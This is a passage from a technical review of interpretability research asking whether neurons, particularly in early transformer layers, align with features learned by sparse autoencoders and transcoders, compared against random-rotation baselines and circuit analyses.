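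Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. It would be no evidence that neurons are the right features, since any rotation of a layer's full set of axes also reconstructs its activations perfectly.

The artificial test doesn't show that trained dictionaries are as bad as random ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also used data with known features, and started another dictionary-learning method from a TopK SAE's directions. Before the dictionary was trained further, the recovered features had an average correlation of 0.87 with the true ones, compared with 0.30 when starting from random directions. The random start needed about 50 rounds of training to reach the level the SAE's directions reached in five.

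### Scores that pass, and scores that are too noisy

Some scores fall when nothing was learned. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching latents to human labels fell sharply in both controls. Another score barely changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

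Single residual coordinates provide similar evidence. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) applied Nalagatla's sign test to a later layer of each of four models. The best coordinate for each category averaged 0.85 to 0.88. When the 50 example tokens were replaced with random ones, the best coordinate scored no more than 0.63 to 0.65 in 95% of draws. Nalagatla's earlier results for untrained models, 0.60 to 0.68, are close to this chance level. The score can therefore detect that a model has learned something about the categories.

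Noise can also make a score useless by hiding real differences or creating false ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, from which Korznikov and colleagues took several of their tests. Two scores that they hadn't used failed several checks. The others also varied when Chanin rescored the same SAE with a different random seed, and were often poor at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones. A small gap between a trained SAE and a random baseline may therefore be due to the test as much as to the SAEs.

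*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests a way to measure this noise. The study scored individual weights on several samples of text and calculated

reliability = 1 − (variance between samples / total variance)

Reliability was about 85–90% for models trained to have mostly zero weights, but barely 50% for an ordinary pretrained model. A few percent of the ordinary models' weights seemed interpretable on a single set of new text, but almost none did after resampling. The same calculation would work for neurons and random directions.

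### What remains of the comparison with rotated axes

These results undermine claims that a neuron represents a learned feature when the only evidence is a high score. A difference in scores between native and rotated axes is still meaningful, because both sets of scores are computed from the same activations. Rotation preserves the information about tokens in those activations, so that information alone can't make the native axes score higher.

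De Varda and colleagues matched the residual coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of other language models. The average correlation was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, so more than 90% of the score did not depend on the choice of axes. But the native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models, and that consistent gap is the evidence that they are special.

For MLP neurons, even a gap doesn't prove that training aligned the axes with features, because the nonlinearity alone can favour neurons over mixtures. To isolate the effect of training, a tester can subtract one gap from the other:

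effect of training = (neurons − rotated axes, trained) − (neurons − rotated axes, untrained)

Suppose neurons score 0.60 and rotated axes 0.45 in the trained model, while in the untrained model they score 0.50 and 0.40. The gap is 0.15 after training, but it was already 0.10 before training. For residual coordinates, de Varda and colleagues found almost no gap before training. The Pythia-1B comparison on word pairs didn't include an untrained model, so we can't subtract the gap that existed before training.

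### Controls for an early-layer test

1. Score the neurons and an equal number of axes from each of many random rotations, using the same activations and the same procedure.
2. Repeat the comparison in two untrained copies of the model, one with random embeddings and one with the trained embeddings. Match the mean and variance of each random weight matrix to the trained one, and subtract the untrained gap.
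3. Feed the trained model a new random vector at every token. If explanations still score well above chance, the scoring method has a flaw.
4. Replace each activation with its average for the current token and score it again. This shows how much of the score comes from token identity. Report features that depend on earlier words, such as word pairs, separately.
5. Shuffle the labels, or score each neuron with another neuron's explanation.
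6. Score everything again on new text, and repeat the test on models trained from different random starts.

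## Whether learned features coincide with neurons, early and late

The tests so far start with a set of axes and check how well features match them. Researchers can also learn the features first, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, which can place its features along any directions. They then check whether those features lie along single neurons, small groups of neurons or mixtures of hundreds. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the learned features would lie near them only by chance.

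### What counts as a match

The simplest case is an SAE trained on the neurons' own activations. Each feature has a direction d of length 1, with one entry per neuron. Cosine similarity, the overlap used earlier, is the usual measure of a match. The cosine between d and neuron i is the entry dᵢ, so if a feature lies along one neuron, its highest cosine with any neuron is 1.

A low best cosine doesn't reveal whether the feature uses four neurons or four hundred. One way to tell is to calculate

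effective number of neurons = 1 / (d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + …)

This is 1 for a single neuron, 3 for an equal mix of three, and about 171 for a random direction in a layer of 512 neurons.

Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another, so both directions can be compared with a neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a high cosine with those of the same neuron. They treat the positive and negative halves of each gated neuron separately. In most of the transcoders they examined, the features formed two clusters, which a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 separated.

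A random direction would almost never pass this threshold. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 residual coordinates and 20,480 signed halves of neurons per layer, so the best cosine between a random direction and any of them is typically about 0.08. But a neuron feature can still differ from its neuron. At a cosine of 0.7, only about half of the feature's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the neuron.

### A model with one layer

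Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The learned features were less mixed, and several that the researchers studied in detail didn't correspond to any neuron.

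Many researchers have since studied learned dictionaries instead of neurons. A one-layer model can't be used to compare early and late layers, because its only layer both receives the embeddings and contributes directly to the prediction. Researchers made that comparison in 2026.

### Matches in early and late layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied their criterion to 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives results for seven of them at a threshold of 0.7. Each number is the share of active features that match a neuron, averaged over the layers in that half of the model.

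| Model and transcoder | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, fewer active features | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, more active features | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The share was higher in the second half of the model for 11 of the 13 transcoders. In the first transcoder listed, it was near zero in the earliest layers and passed 50% around the middle.

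These shares count a feature each time it is active, so frequent features get more weight. On average, neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others. In the same Gemma 3 4B transcoder two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6, they make up only 9% of the dictionary but 64% of its activity.

The two Gemma 3 4B transcoders approximate the same MLPs, but their shares for the first half of the layers are 22% and 41%. The second has about three times as many features active per token. The number of early matches therefore depends on how the transcoder was built as well as on the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the early share varies with initialization and training. They also suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make a transcoder less likely to copy them.

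They found a similar pattern in attribution graphs, which trace the features that contribute to a particular prediction. In the first third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, neuron features made up 25% of the 100 most influential features per token, but only 13% of the ten most influential. In the last third, they made up 60% of both groups. The early share was also lower among the ten most influential features in seven of the eight other transcoders they tested this way. So the early features that matter most to a prediction are less likely to match a neuron than early features in general.

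A feature and a neuron with matching weights could still be active on different text. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski took about 300 pairs from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B whose write directions matched closely, and used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature was active. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher when the read directions also had a cosine of at least 0.7, but only about 0.61 when that cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5. This supports requiring both directions to match.

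This check included only one early layer, layer 5 of 34. Its median AUC was 0.91, against at least 0.98 in the layers from 20 onwards, but the sample deliberately included pairs with poorly matching read directions. Early neuron features therefore seem to be real, though less common.

### Features that return after retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether retraining produces the same features, as others have done for SAEs. They trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other. With about 256,000 features per transcoder, 20,400 had a match, and 62% of those were neuron features. With a million, 22,000 had a match, and 48% of those were neuron features. The larger dictionary found few more stable features, and the count stayed close to 20,480, the number of signed neuron halves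 in the layer.

Those transcoders allow a fixed number of active features per token. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold, and its results were quite different. About 67,000 of 262,000 features returned, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this group. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the MLP is therefore too strong. The Gemma 3 transcoders in the depth comparison also use JumpReLU.

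The random start also affects where features end up. In the transcoders with a fixed number of active features, the read directions of neuron features had moved almost completely away from their random starting directions. The other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so many of these features partly keep the direction they started with. In the one JumpReLU transcoder checked, most active features had moved far from where they started.

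Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the transcoder's read directions to those of the neurons, with a little noise added. The share of features whose read direction had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same error faster. Features can therefore stay near neurons without making the transcoder worse, though ordinary training doesn't put most of them there. All these experiments used layer 22, so they don't show whether early features would also stay near neurons, or how many would return after retraining. Running both tests on layers 0 to 7 would show how much of the low early share comes from the transcoder.

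### Testing the criterion where neurons are the features

A low share of matches would be more informative if we knew how often the method finds neurons when those neurons are the right features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on simple children's stories that can help measure this. The model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each. At each token, every layer keeps only its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

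As a test of whether this worked, a language model described each of 100 random neurons based on the examples that activated it most strongly. The model then used each description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, same prediction error | 0.605 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

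Width explains little of the improvement, because the ordinary model with as many neurons scored only 0.667. Some of the gap may arise because the test counts tokens with weak activity as active examples, and an ordinary neuron is active on many more tokens, often weakly. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest neurons per token when comparing neurons with dictionaries, and doing the same here would make the comparison fairer.

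The result is still surprising, because Bricken and colleagues had tried training for sparse activity and given up on it. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons weren't cleanly interpretable. They explained this with a toy model that has one neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is

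¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A polysemantic neuron is therefore better for prediction, even without superposition.

Sparse Transformer doesn't refute this argument. It has thousands of neurons per layer and uses very simple text, so it has less need to combine features. A neuron could also score well in the sorting test while having a second, rarer meaning. Korznikov and colleagues don't give scores by layer, but their examples include a layer 0 neuron that responds to verbs of planning, such as "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss". Neurons in a first layer can therefore represent more than single tokens when training encourages it.

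Korznikov and colleagues next trained an SAE and a transcoder on layer 2, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. A perfect method would recover the neurons' output vectors. For each neuron, they took the highest cosine similarity between its output vector and any learned feature. These averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Random directions would reach about 0.23, since the residual stream has only 256 dimensions.

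So even where the neurons are the features by design, the average SAE match would fall below a threshold of 0.6. When an SAE's features don't match neurons, the SAE may be the reason. Transcoders do better but can also miss neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained an MLP to imitate the layer 17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B, using the same design and width. Only 73% of the original neurons had a match in the copy at a threshold of 0.7. Neurons with larger activations were more likely to have a match.

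### Features that use a few neurons

The criterion puts every feature below the threshold in one group, whether the feature uses three neurons or a thousand. This matters for early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found word pairs spread over a few neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined a feature of this kind in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They asked the model to translate the Russian word for "red", and three polysemantic neurons became active. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on various colour words, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had a feature that responded only to "red", whose write direction was close to

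0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + two smaller terms

The combination of four neurons had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Four neurons chosen to fit a random direction would reach about 0.16.

This seems to be common in that layer. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, when a feature was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 strongest in 63% of cases on average. If neurons and features were unrelated, we would expect about 1%, or somewhat more for neurons that are often active. Only about one in eight features in use there is a neuron feature, so most of the others must also be connected to particular neurons.

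To study how such spreading can arise, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons in layer 2 of their model. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 of the ordinary neurons accounted for 80% of the response. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each ordinary neuron's activity. One ordinary neuron combined words for body parts with expressions of time.

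Neurons can fail the criterion and still match features better than random directions do. Suppose a feature is an equal mix of 20 out of 1,024 neurons. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√20, or 0.22, far below the threshold. But the best of 1,024 random directions would typically reach only 0.11. Each of the 20 neurons therefore matches the feature twice as well as the best random direction, even though none counts as a match. The near-zero share in the earliest layers of Gemma 3 4B is thus compatible with a clear advantage for neurons over random directions.

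These results suggest using a learned dictionary to study narrow features in an early layer, such as the word pairs tested earlier, because it can combine the contributions of several neurons into one unit. But a dictionary feature that matches no neuron and doesn't reappear after retraining may be an artefact of the dictionary.

### Circuits made of neurons

Besides comparing where features lie, researchers can ask which units the model needs to produce an answer, as Arora and colleagues did in their study of verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B. They used "circuit" to mean a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour, and they counted a neuron separately at each token where it matters.

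To measure the model's choice, they subtracted the score it gives the wrong verb from the score it gives the right one. Call this difference m. They then replaced some units' activations with averages and compared

faithfulness = [m(only the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here "nothing" means every unit has its average value. Suppose the full model has a difference of 5 and the model with every unit averaged has a difference of 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If everything except the circuit gives 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness is necessary because a circuit could reproduce the behaviour by itself even when other units could also produce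 it.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The researchers used a better method for ranking units to find the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Neurons chosen this way did about as well as SAE features, and results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

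We would expect the factor of 100 if the neuron axes are special, but output coordinates aren't a random rotation of the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and only 4,096 output coordinates. The highest-ranked output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-ranked neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Building circuits from randomly rotated activations would be a more direct test.

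The labelled neurons for verb agreement are all in layers 12 to 31 of 32. Those at the subject are mostly in middle layers and respond to things like plural nouns, while those just before the verb are mostly in the last layers. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Eight of the 23 are in early layers (0 to 6).

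The two neurons in the "Dallas" group are both early, in layers 0 and 5. Multiplying their activations by a constant changed the model's top answer, as it did for every other group except "state", half of whose neurons are in layers 0 to 4. Some early neurons can therefore affect an answer in the way their descriptions suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and the constant for each group separately, and they didn't try random groups. The layer 0 neuron in the "Dallas" group also isn't specific to Dallas, since its description is mainly about Houston.

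Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders as replacements for the MLPs. For the neuron version, they kept only the strongest neurons at each token and trained a linear correction for the MLP's output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's with this version than with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to have little effect on predictions.

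These studies give a reason to start with neurons when tracing how an early layer contributes to an answer. Neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. Describing what each early neuron responds to is harder, because its activity may combine several features.

### Splitting a neuron into parts

One way to deal with polysemantic neurons is to keep them and separate their meanings. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced a method called ROTATE that does this from the weights alone, without running the model on text:

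1. Multiply the neuron's weight vector w by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary.
2. Search for a direction v close to w for which a few tokens have much larger scores than the rest.
3. Ignore those tokens from now on and repeat the search, 50 times in all.

The second step uses kurtosis, the measure applied earlier to oversized residual coordinates, but calculates it over the vocabulary. The search minimises

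−λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ sets the balance between finding a few outstanding tokens and staying close to the neuron. Each v is called a channel. The name ROTATE refers to turning w into v, so it has nothing to do with the random rotations used as a baseline.

The idea is based on neurons that an earlier study had linked to single concepts in two language models. These neurons typically had higher kurtosis than at least 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

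To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe it, then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. For comparison, they took the SAE features most closely aligned with the neuron's weights and tested them in the same way. These are the pass rates for 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26:

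| Source of the descriptions | Layer 4 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two SAE versions | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Chance | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The paper suggests that early neurons may be harder to separate, because the advantage over SAEs is larger in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Within Gemma, though, the early layer did as well as the later one, and slightly better relative to chance. Avrahamy and colleagues report better-than-chance results in further tests at early, middle and late depths, with the largest gains in middle and late layers.

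They also removed single channels from a neuron's weights. On text assigned to the removed channel, the neuron's activation fell to nearly zero, and on other text it hardly changed. Part of this follows from how they assigned the text. If v has length 1, removing it changes the neuron's reading of an input x from w · x to

w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

They assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x, so the subtraction tends to be largest for those texts. The test with newly written texts is stronger evidence that the channels describe what the neuron does.

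For early layers, ROTATE is an alternative to replacing neurons with a dictionary. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, the channels ROTATE found in a neuron described its behaviour better than nearby SAE features did. Comparing early weights with the vocabulary is reasonable in this model because it uses the same vectors to embed and predict tokens. In models with separate vectors, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison is less reliable near the input, and Avrahamy and colleagues used middle and late layers for their main tests there.

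The method can't show that neurons are better starting points than random directions, because it would also find channels in a random mixture of neurons' weights. If neurons are better starting points, the method should need fewer channels to account for a neuron than for a mixture.
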